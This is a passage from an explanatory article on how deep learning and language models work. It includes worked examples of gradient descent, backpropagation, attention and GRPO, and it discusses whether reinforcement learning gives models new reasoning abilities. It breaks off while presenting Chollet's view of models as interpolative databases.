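# How deep learning works, and what the pattern-recognition view of AI gets right and wrong

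## How a neural network learns from examples

Deep learning is the method behind today's chatbots, translation programs and image recognisers, and researchers disagree about what it produces. Some think these systems only recognise and recombine patterns from their training data, which keeps them far from human intelligence. Others think a system that fits its data well enough can acquire rules, internal models and some degree of understanding.

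To build a neural network, engineers choose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, feed it examples, and run an automatic training procedure that changes the numbers until the outputs come close to the right answers, rather than writing the rules by hand. The adjustable numbers are called parameters, and most of them are also called weights. A model can have hundreds of layers and millions to trillions of parameters, as the mathematician Oleksii Krupchytskyi explains in Penn State's *Can Mathematics Reveal the Depth of Deep Learning?* (2026). Whatever the system has learned from its data is stored in its parameters, so both views are claims about what the training procedure can put there.

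### Neurons and layers

The building block is the artificial neuron, which takes its name and some loose inspiration from the brain cell. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with one further number, the bias, and puts the total through a simple bend. The most common bend is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive total on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

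output = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. If its inputs are 3 and 1, the total is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the neuron outputs 4. If the inputs are swapped, the total is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it outputs 0. Its output is positive, roughly, when the first input is large compared with the second.

A layer is a row of neurons that all receive the same inputs, each with its own weights. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers, and a network with many of them is deep. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) teaches these ideas to high-school students from a 2015 textbook and notes that the newest commercial models still use all of them. Language models arrange their layers in a more elaborate design, the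 transformer, which has networks of this plain kind among its main parts.

Without the bend, a hundred layers could do no more than one. A neuron that multiplies by 3, followed by one that multiplies by 2, does the same job as a single neuron that multiplies by 6, and whole layers combine in the same way. A single linear layer can do very little with raw images. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, use the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Compared pixel by pixel, two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can have almost nothing in common, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same snow can be nearly identical. A weighted sum of pixels cannot group the two Samoyeds together without including the wolf.

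### Gradient descent by hand

Training requires examples labeled with the right answers, called the training data, and a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. A common loss is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the network's outputs and the right answers. Training searches for weights that make the loss small. Practitioners hold back a separate set of examples, called the test data, and use it after training to measure how well the network does on examples not used to set its weights.

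The smallest possible network has one weight, no bias and no activation function: y = wx. Suppose the training data are two points, (1, 2) and (2, 4). A person can see at once that w should be 2, but the training procedure can use only the local slope of the loss to find it.

The weight w starts at 0.5. The outputs are 0.5 and 1, the gaps are −1.5 and −3, and the loss, measured as mean squared error, is (2.25 + 9) / 2 = 5.625. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. For a single example it is 2 × (output − answer) × input, which is −3 for the first point and −12 for the second, or −7.5 on average. Because the gradient is negative, raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction opposite to the gradient, and a chosen step size controls how far. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−7.5) = 1.25, and the loss falls to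 about 1.41.

| Steps taken | w | Mean squared error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5.625 | −7.5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.406 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 1.625 | 0.352 | −1.875 |
| 3 | 1.8125 | 0.088 | −0.9375 |

The distance between w and 2 halves with each step, so after ten steps w is about 1.9985. With a step size of 0.4, w would alternate between 0.5 and 3.5 forever, and with a larger one it would move further from 2 at every step.

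A real network applies the same rule to every weight at once. LeCun and colleagues picture the loss as a hilly landscape over all possible weights. The gradient points in the steepest uphill direction, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Averaging over millions of examples before each step would be slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and uses a new batch for each step. In the toy case, a batch of one point would give a gradient of either −3 or −12. Both estimates have the right sign but the wrong size, which is usually good enough.

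### Backpropagation

In a network with more than one layer, a weight near the input affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation calculates that weight's gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the output. By the chain rule, if a small change in A changes B by three times as much, and a change in B changes C by twice as much, then the change in A changes C by six times as much.

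Take a network with one hidden neuron and one output:

h = ReLU(w₁ × x), output = w₂ × h

Let x = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, and let the right answer be 5. Running forwards, the hidden total is 1, so h = 1, the output is 3, and the squared error is (3 − 5)² = 4. Then the error goes back:

1. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 for each unit of output.
2. The output changes by h = 1 for each unit of w₂, so the gradient for w₂ is −4 × 1 = −4.
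3. The output changes by w₂ = 3 for each unit of h, so the rate at the hidden neuron is −4 × 3 = −12.
4. The hidden total is positive, where ReLU has a slope of 1, and the −12 passes through unchanged.
5. The hidden total changes by x = 2 for each unit of w₁, so the gradient for w₁ is −12 × 2 = −24.

With a step size of 0.01, w₂ becomes 3.04 and w₁ becomes 0.74. The output is then about 4.50, and the squared error drops from 4 to about 0.25.

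Each weight's gradient is the error signal from above times the input from below, −4 × 1 for one weight and −12 × 2 for the other. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) uses this pattern to take the reader from fitting a straight line to backpropagation. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in one backward sweep, because every weight leading into a neuron shares the same error signal. Finding them by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would take a million reruns for a million weights.

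The slope of the bend also matters. If w₁ had been −0.5, the hidden total would have been −1, ReLU would have had a slope of zero, and no error would have reached w₁. A neuron that is off for one example learns nothing from it, though it may be on for the next. Older networks used a smooth S-shaped bend, the sigmoid, whose slope is never more than a quarter. Ten such layers shrink the signal about a millionfold, ignoring the effect of the weights. This is a large part of why ReLU made deep networks so much easier to train. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) recall that improvement as a pleasant surprise in *Deep Learning for AI*.

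Several groups discovered backpropagation independently in the 1970s and 1980s, but by the late 1990s most of the field had given up on it. The toy problem in the table has a single valley with the answer at the bottom. A deep network's landscape has a vast number of dips, and people expected gradient descent to get stuck in a bad one. LeCun and colleagues report that this rarely happens with large networks, and that training nearly always ends at solutions of similar quality wherever it starts. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, call it an apparent miracle that the procedure works at all and hold that the starting point does matter. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because engineers have spent years picking designs whose landscapes are easy to descend. One popular device, the skip connection, adds a layer's input to its output,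 and Balestriero and colleagues cite a proof that this makes the local landscape better behaved.

### From edges to objects

Backpropagation gives a hidden neuron no target of its own. It adjusts the neuron's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss at the network's output, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out what the neuron responds to. In image networks they found a fairly orderly progression. LeCun and colleagues describe a first layer that responds to edges at particular angles and places, a second that responds to small arrangements of edges, a third that combines those into parts of familiar objects, and later layers that respond to whole objects. *Zoom In*, an article in the online journal *Distill*, traces individual connections inside a trained network and shows how some detectors combine simpler ones. Curve detectors feed a circle detector; detectors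 for eyes, snout, fur and tongue feed a dog's head detector; and wheel and window detectors feed a car detector.

Engineers partly built this order in. The convolutional networks that led image recognition in the 2010s process small patches of the picture first and larger areas later, so an early layer could hardly respond to a whole dog. In newer vision transformers, any layer can draw on the entire image. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) examines these transformers layer by layer and still finds colours and patterns early and objects late. So the order seems to come partly from the task and the training.

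*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes an effort to annotate about 6,600 features from three vision transformers. Features in the early and late layers were generally easy to interpret, but those in the middle were less so. The middle features included the gap between two objects and the vanishing point of a perspective view, which are properties of a picture but hardly parts of anything.

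This approach gained wide attention in 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet Challenge, a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 classes such as "bird", "bus" and "sofa". AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers and 62 million parameters, was trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs and reached an accuracy of 60%. Balestriero and colleagues note that it was the first deep network to win, that only deep networks entered the later rounds, and that by 2017 the best had reached 81%, arguably better than most people. According to Bengio and colleagues, AlexNet was basically the kind of network LeCun's group had been developing for many years, with a few novelties such as ReLU. They credit the victory to the labelled images that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had collected and to Alex Krizhevsky's efficient use of graphics chips.

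### Why "curve fitting" is accurate

Critics often dismiss deep learning as curve fitting. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said "With four parameters I can fit an elephant", and a model with a trillion parameters can presumably fit anything. Freeborn (2026) quotes this remark in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* and agrees that, taken literally, neural networks "really are sophisticated curve fitters", but he argues that they often do understand things in a limited sense.

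The literal sense is easy to check for a network of ReLU neurons. Here is one with a single input, three hidden neurons and an output that adds them up:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

Below x = 0, all three neurons output zero and the graph is flat. Between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active, and the line climbs to a height of 1. At x = 1, the second neuron becomes active and turns the line downwards until it reaches zero at x = 2, where the third levels it off. The graph is tent-shaped, with four straight pieces joined at three kinks.

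With two inputs, the graph becomes a surface of flat facets. With thousands of inputs, the network still divides the space of all possible inputs into flat-sided regions, applies one linear formula inside each region, and joins the formulas at the borders. Training moves the borders and tilts the facets until the surface passes close to the data. Balestriero and colleagues show a slice of this space for a small network that separates photographs of Egyptian cats from photographs of tabbies. Even this slice contains an enormous number of regions. The border between the two breeds looks jagged because the last layer makes a single flat cut, which the four layers before it fold repeatedly.

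The folding is what depth contributes. Take a layer of two neurons that computes a tent on the interval from 0 to 1, going up from 0 to 1 over the first half and back down over the second:

T(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½)

Feeding the output into a second layer of the same kind produces two tents, because the second layer's input now rises from 0 to 1 and falls back. A third layer makes four. Ten layers, with twenty neurons in total, give 1,024 straight pieces, while the same twenty neurons in a single layer can give at most 21. Guido Montúfar and colleagues proved more generally in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) that the number of pieces a network can make grows exponentially with its depth, because each layer reuses what the layers before it computed. This result only establishes what is possible. A network also cannot place its thousand pieces independently,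 because they share weights and must meet at the edges.

The flat-pieces picture gives the pattern-recognition view some support. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is a straight line beyond its last kink. A network trained on a few periods of a sine wave may follow the wave closely over that range, then continue in a straight line outside it. More training on the same range doesn't penalize this error. But if the data come from y = 2x, continuing in a straight line is exactly right, and the fitted curve is the rule itself. Describing a network as a fitted curve therefore doesn't settle whether it has learned the underlying rule.

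### The universal approximation theorem

A theorem that often comes up at this point sets out how much a network can represent. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) counts it among the few parts of deep learning that mathematicians understand relatively well. George Cybenko proved the best-known version in 1989, for sigmoid neurons:

For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error greater than zero, some network with one hidden layer gives an output within that margin of the function's value at every point in the region.

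Later work extended the result to any continuous bend that is not a polynomial, including ReLU. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, uses bumps to explain why it holds. Neurons can combine to make a bump anywhere, the output weights set each bump's height, and enough bumps side by side will trace any shape. The tents above can serve as these bumps. If there is a tent at each of a row of closely spaced points, scaled to the height of the target there, the sum of the tents connects those heights with straight lines.

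This construction is impractical when there are many inputs. Ten bumps might be enough for one input, but two inputs would need a grid of a hundred, and an ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 pixels. Andrew Barron later showed that functions without too much fine wiggling can need far fewer neurons. For these functions, quadrupling the number of neurons halves the error bound, even with many inputs. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, sets out the proofs of the universal approximation theorems and their limits. The theorems don't establish how many neurons a task needs, whether gradient descent will find the right weights, or whether a network trained on finite data will do well on anything else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats these as separate problems because a good network may be of no practical use if training never reaches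 it, and a close fit to the training examples may not lead to good results on new ones.

The universal approximation theorem supports the optimistic view of AI less than people sometimes suppose. The argument for that view is that intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, and that a big enough network can be intelligent because networks can approximate any function. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, replies that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists. It adds that the theorem presupposes a stable function to approximate, which complex systems may not have. This second objection has some force for a stock market, where regularities shift as people act on them, but very little for arithmetic. The paper does concede that the capacity to represent things is not the bottleneck, which seems right. The concession gives up little,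 though, because a sufficiently fine lookup table can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and nobody thinks a lookup table understands anything.

Practical results also support this. Balestriero and colleagues observe that networks with a single hidden layer, which the theorem covers, fit their training data easily but do poorly on new data. Deep networks fit their training data and also do well on new data.

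### New cases

A network generalises when it gives correct outputs for cases that were not in its training data. A network that fits its training data but fails to generalise has overfitted. It has typically learned chance features of those examples, such as measurement noise, along with or instead of the process that produced the examples.

Many different functions fit the two points from the worked example with zero loss. The line y = 2x does, and so does y = x² − x + 2, which gives 8 at x = 3 where the line gives 6. A third is a function with a narrow tent of height 2 over x = 1, another of height 4 over x = 2, and zero everywhere else. This function has only memorised the two answers, and it outputs zero for x = 1.5 or x = 3. Gradient descent arrived at doubling only because the model had the form y = wx, and w = 2 is the only value that fits both points. A large network can represent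 all three functions and countless others, and researchers still dispute why training so often finds one that generalises.

Test data can rule out some of the candidates. A held-out point at (3, 6), for example, would rule out both the quadratic and the tents. But the source of the test examples affects what a test can reveal, and it is usually the same as the source of the training data. The training distribution is the range of cases from which the training data are drawn, together with how often each kind of case occurs. Frequency matters as much as range. Balestriero and colleagues mention two widely used collections of face photographs, one with a large share of smiling people and another with a large share of dark-haired women. A network that learns to generate faces from such a collection will reproduce the imbalance and still have a low loss, because the imbalance is part of what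 it was fitting.

Most machine learning theory assumes that new cases come from the training distribution. Bengio and colleagues call this unrealistic, because the world changes and people's actions change it, and they say that even the best systems of 2021 tended to do worse outside the laboratory. Testing on data from the training distribution doesn't reveal this problem. For example, if the training and test inputs for the doubling problem all lie between 0 and 10, a network that has learned w = 2 passes the test. A network that has covered that range with a row of narrow tent-shaped bumps also passes, and its error can be made as small as desired. At x = 1,000, the first network outputs 2,000 and the second outputs 0.

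## How a language model is built, trained and run

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. To write an answer, software picks one piece, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, over and over. Much of the argument about pattern recognition is now about language models because ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Almost all language models use the transformer, the design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

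### Tokens and embeddings

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token can be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment with no meaning of its own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network receives only these numbers, not the letters in a word.

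The token numbers are just labels, and their size has no useful meaning, so the model looks each one up in a table that holds a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token. This vector is the token's embedding, and training sets its entries along with the other parameters. The model also needs information about word order, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three embeddings. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the standard description, in which the model adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Many newer models introduce position at the next stage instead.

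### Attention on three words

The embedding of "bat" is the same in a text about baseball as in one about caves. Attention is the operation that brings in the context. The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of parameters to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others to decide how much of each value to mix in. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the formula is:

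Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key. The softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

In the phrase "her baseball bat", the query for "bat" might be (2, 0, 2, 0). The keys have four entries, so √d is 2. To keep the example readable, the values have two entries, one for sport and one for animals. The entries in a real model have no such labels.

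| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| baseball | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (2, 0) |
| bat | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (1.58, 0.24). The model adds this to the existing vector for "bat". If that vector began with equal amounts of sport and animal, (1, 1), it is now (2.58, 1.24), with about twice as much sport as animal.

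Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. When each key has hundreds of entries, the raw scores can get very large. The softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one word and have almost no slope for backpropagation to use.

In a model that generates text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first word, "her", therefore puts a weight of 1 on itself, and the second, "baseball", splits its weight between "her" and itself. Each layer also has several sets of the three matrices, called heads, which run in parallel and can pick up different relations between words.

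The parameters are the numbers in the matrices, which stay the same for every text. The attention weights in the table are not parameters, because the model computes them afresh for each text. A transformer is still a fitted function, but how it combines its inputs depends on what they are.

### From vectors to the next token

After attention, each token's vector goes through a feed-forward network, which is the plain kind of network described in the previous section, with one hidden layer:

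output = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. The model adds the network's output to the vector that went in. Attention and the feed-forward network together make one layer, and a large model may have a hundred layers, each with its own parameters.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector of the last token to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and after "her baseball bat" the model gave "broke" a score of 3, "was" a score of 2 and "sang" a score of 0. The probabilities would be 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The software can pick the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. The random draw is why the same question can get different answers.

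### Next-token training

The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, needs no labels, because the text itself supplies the right answers. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

If the text continues with "was", the loss is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. If it continues with "broke", the loss is 0.35. The gradient of the loss with respect to each token's score is that token's probability, minus 1 if it is the actual next token. If the next token is "was", the gradients are +0.71 for "broke", −0.74 for "was" and +0.04 for "sang", so gradient descent raises the score of "was" and lowers the other two. Backpropagation carries these gradients back through the layers to every matrix and embedding.

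Because no token can attend to later ones, a single pass over a thousand-token document yields about a thousand predictions to learn from. Recurrent networks, which led the field before transformers, had to process text one word at a time and compress everything processed so far into a single fixed-size vector. Keller and Eisenmann say that the switch to transformers made training on huge collections of text practical, and that researchers were surprised by how many tasks the resulting models could do.

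A model reaches the lowest possible loss when its probabilities match the true frequencies in the training distribution. Pretraining therefore rewards reproducing what people write, including their errors. If a misconception appears more often than its correction, the model should assign it a higher probability.

### What scaling laws predict

Bigger models trained on more text reach a lower loss, and the improvement is regular enough to forecast. The formulas that do this are called scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models and fitted this one, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

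loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. The 1.69 estimates the unpredictability of the text itself, which more parameters or training text can't reduce. The other two terms shrink slowly. Halving the 0.08 takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the 0.16 takes about 12 times as much text. The computation needed for training grows with the product of parameters and text, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much. A later reanalysis by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with the fit and arrived at different constants, but kept the same form of equation.

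A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over the whole training distribution, which is a poor guide to any particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to zero. The model has learned arithmetic, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.0003. The formula also does not predict how the model will do on text unlike the training data, or what later stages of training will do. A smooth fall in loss does not favour either view of deep learning, because storing more patterns and learning a rule both lower the loss.

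### The stages after pretraining

A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, as in an exam paper. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests followed by good responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the training text is now the kind a helpful assistant would write.

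In the next stage, people compare responses, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which ones people prefer. The engineers then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. On those tasks, engineers can use the check instead of the reward model. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, became central to the "reasoning" models that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

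The change from imitation is easiest to see in the two objectives, which Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, put side by side. In both, x is a problem and y a response:

imitation: maximise the sum of log p(y | x) over the example responses y

reinforcement: maximise the average reward R(x, y) over responses y that the model itself generates

Imitation training makes a model more likely to write solutions that somebody has supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a checker grades their final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so the model can be rewarded for a solution that no person ever wrote.

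A popular method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. Say a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This gives +1.73 for the correct attempts and −0.58 for the others. Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the other attempts. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

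### New abilities or sharper ones?

Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things the base model could already do. If a model can learn only from its own successes, this may be the case. That would agree well with the pattern-recognition view, since the base model's abilities come from fitting text.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning gives models reasoning abilities that their base models lack. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, the models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion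 parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results. In one test, the researchers read the working behind a base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it could solve, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them.

Later experiments pointed the same way. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a small base model write solutions to competition problems, and substituted the trained model's most likely token only where it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" alone recovered 35%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught a model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forwards or backwards, and it picked between the two methods at random. Reinforcement learning taught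 it which method suited which puzzle, and accuracy on harder puzzles rose above 95%. Models taught only one method never discovered the other.

The best evidence on the other side comes from an artificial setting where the researchers knew everything the model had seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on single rewriting steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts by merging steps. It went straight from "bae" to "a", a valid move that its training text had never contained. A pretrained model with 4 billion parameters also learned to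 merge steps when simplifying logic circuits. It also applied a shortcut correctly in 7 of 9 circuits, although no example had shown the shortcut and no training problem had required it.

*KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent trained this way did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. But sixteen is a small number here, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed far more attempts to overtake the trained ones.

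Whether an ability is "already there" in a base model depends on the definition. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a base model gives every possible proof some probability, and in that sense no proof can be new. A solution with a 1% chance per attempt will turn up within 256 attempts 92% of the time. At one in 100,000, it will turn up 0.3% of the time, which is hard to call an existing ability. Sharpening can also produce abilities that look new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds complex solutions by improving the simple steps they consist of. If a model gets each step of a ten-step solution right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, but if it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 60% of attempts.

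In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, until they performed each one almost perfectly, and then tested them on sequences that mixed the two. None of the models solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning didn't improve two of them, but it raised the third's single-attempt score to 48%. Qu found in the logs that the third model had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems, which was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. When Qu gave one of the other two models 100 worked examples of mixed sequences, its single-attempt score reached 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

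Engineers have found ways to supply the first success. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes coding tasks that a base model never solved. Giving partial credit for each test passed allowed the model to start learning, and it went on to solve nearly all of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a few worked solutions, supplied by a teacher and chosen to be at the edge of each model's ability. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Part of the 9.8-point gain is imitation, though, since the new methods came from the teacher.

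So the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has seems too strong, though it describes a lot of ordinary training quite well. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they don't establish a general limit.

### Why written steps matter

The trained model in the token-swapping experiment also wrote about twice as much as its base model, 6,504 tokens per solution compared with 3,248. Much of this extra text is chain of thought, the intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer and can read back as it continues.

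To add 9999 + 1 on paper, people start from the right. Nine plus one is ten, so they write 0 and carry 1, then repeat this in each column until the last carry becomes the leading 1 of 10000. Each step needs only one column and one carry. A model that answers immediately has to start from the left, and its first digit depends on what happens at the far right. The answer to 9998 + 1 begins with a 9, but the answer to 9999 + 1 begins with a 1. The network therefore has to work out the whole chain of carries before it produces the first digit.

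Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that two older models with 7 billion parameters took a shortcut in addition, checking only the next column for a carry. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so whether the answer begins with 3 or 4 depends on the last column, and the models often got that first digit wrong. A rule that checks one column ahead and guesses at random in unclear cases predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit. One model scored 97.1% and the other 94.6%. The worst case for such a rule is a sum like 9999 + 1, where every column but the last adds up to 9.

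Those models had learned the shortcut, but a single pass can in principle do better. Each column produces a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, passes one along if they add up to exactly 9, and stops it if they add up to 8 or less. A circuit can classify all the columns at once, then check for each position whether some column to the right produces a carry and every column in between passes it along. This takes a fixed number of stages however long the numbers are.

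Other problems seem to require steps done in sequence. One example is finding the final order of five cups after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Following the instructions one at a time is easy, but nobody knows a method that finds the final order in a fixed number of parallel stages, and most theorists think there isn't one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses this kind of task as its example. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it should be unable to solve the problem in a single pass if the list is long enough. If it writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, it only has to work out one rearrangement per pass.

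Kolaitis and Sengupta survey the theorems that make this precise. They involve two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains those that circuits of fixed depth can solve, with gates for AND, OR, NOT and majority vote, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. PTIME contains those that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The results cover slightly different idealised transformers, with numerical precision that grows slowly with the input in most cases:

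| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything that needs one reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems in PTIME |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

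*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proved several of these results. In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, so it writes out a record of every move. To find the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape, it uses attention to look up the record of the machine's last visit there.

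Most experts believe that PTIME is larger than TC⁰, but no one has proved it. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves a result that doesn't depend on it. For any reasonable number of steps r that is at least the input length, and any ε above zero, r^(1+ε) steps solve some problems that r steps can't, so there is no point beyond which more written steps stop helping.

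Like the universal approximation theorem, these results show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. A model can also make a mistake at step 40 and carry it through to the end. Still, a model does more total work when it writes a longer answer, so these results undercut the common argument that a language model can't really compute because it does a fixed amount of work per token.

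### The system around the network

A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, but it can still learn within a conversation. Given "tiva 3 is 7, tiva 5 is 11, tiva 10 is", a good model will continue with 21, even though "tiva" is an invented word. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples become part of the input, and the model uses them through attention. The effect ends when the examples leave the context, which is the text the model can process at one time. A later section discusses whether such systems can learn lastingly after release.

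Current products add a good deal of software around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness assembles the input, reads the output, calls tools and keeps track of what has happened. If the model writes a request to run code, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The harness can also save notes to a file and put them into a later context, so that information outlasts a single conversation even though the parameters don't change.

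A harness can change how a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained the same model with and without various harnesses on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the most successful harness, the long text stays in a file and the model sees only parts of it. The model writes programs that split the text and pass the pieces to fresh copies of the model. The model without a harness often did better on the short training tasks, but much less of its improvement carried over to the long ones. With the harness, scores on the long tasks rose nearly in step with scores on the short ones.

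Their explanation is that the harness turns an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces. A text of 256,000 tokens may be far outside anything the model trained on, even though each short piece of it is routine. This explanation fits the pattern-recognition view of the network fairly well, while allowing the whole system to handle tasks beyond the model's training range. The approach still depends on someone or something finding the right way to divide the problem, and some strategies that worked on short texts, such as writing out long lists by hand, failed on longer ones.

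A conclusion about the network alone may not hold for the product built on it. The same model can fail to multiply two fifty-digit numbers when it has to answer at once, but succeed when the software around it lets it run code.

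## The case that deep learning is bounded pattern recognition

The most developed version of the pattern-recognition view starts from the fact that a language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, presents this version in the 2025 text of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He argues that a trained network is a curve fitted to data, that such a curve can only store information, and that a fixed store of information can only be used to look things up.

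In Chollet's account, a language model that learns to predict the next token across the whole web stores millions of small text-processing programs as well as facts and sentences, and a prompt works as an address for retrieving them. "How do you sort a list in Python? Answer like a pirate" retrieves a piece of knowledge and then a program for changing style. Because the entries lie on a continuous curve, the model can also produce anything between them, and Chollet calls the result an "interpolative database". This explains how a model can write sentences that nobody has written before even though it can only blend what it has stored.

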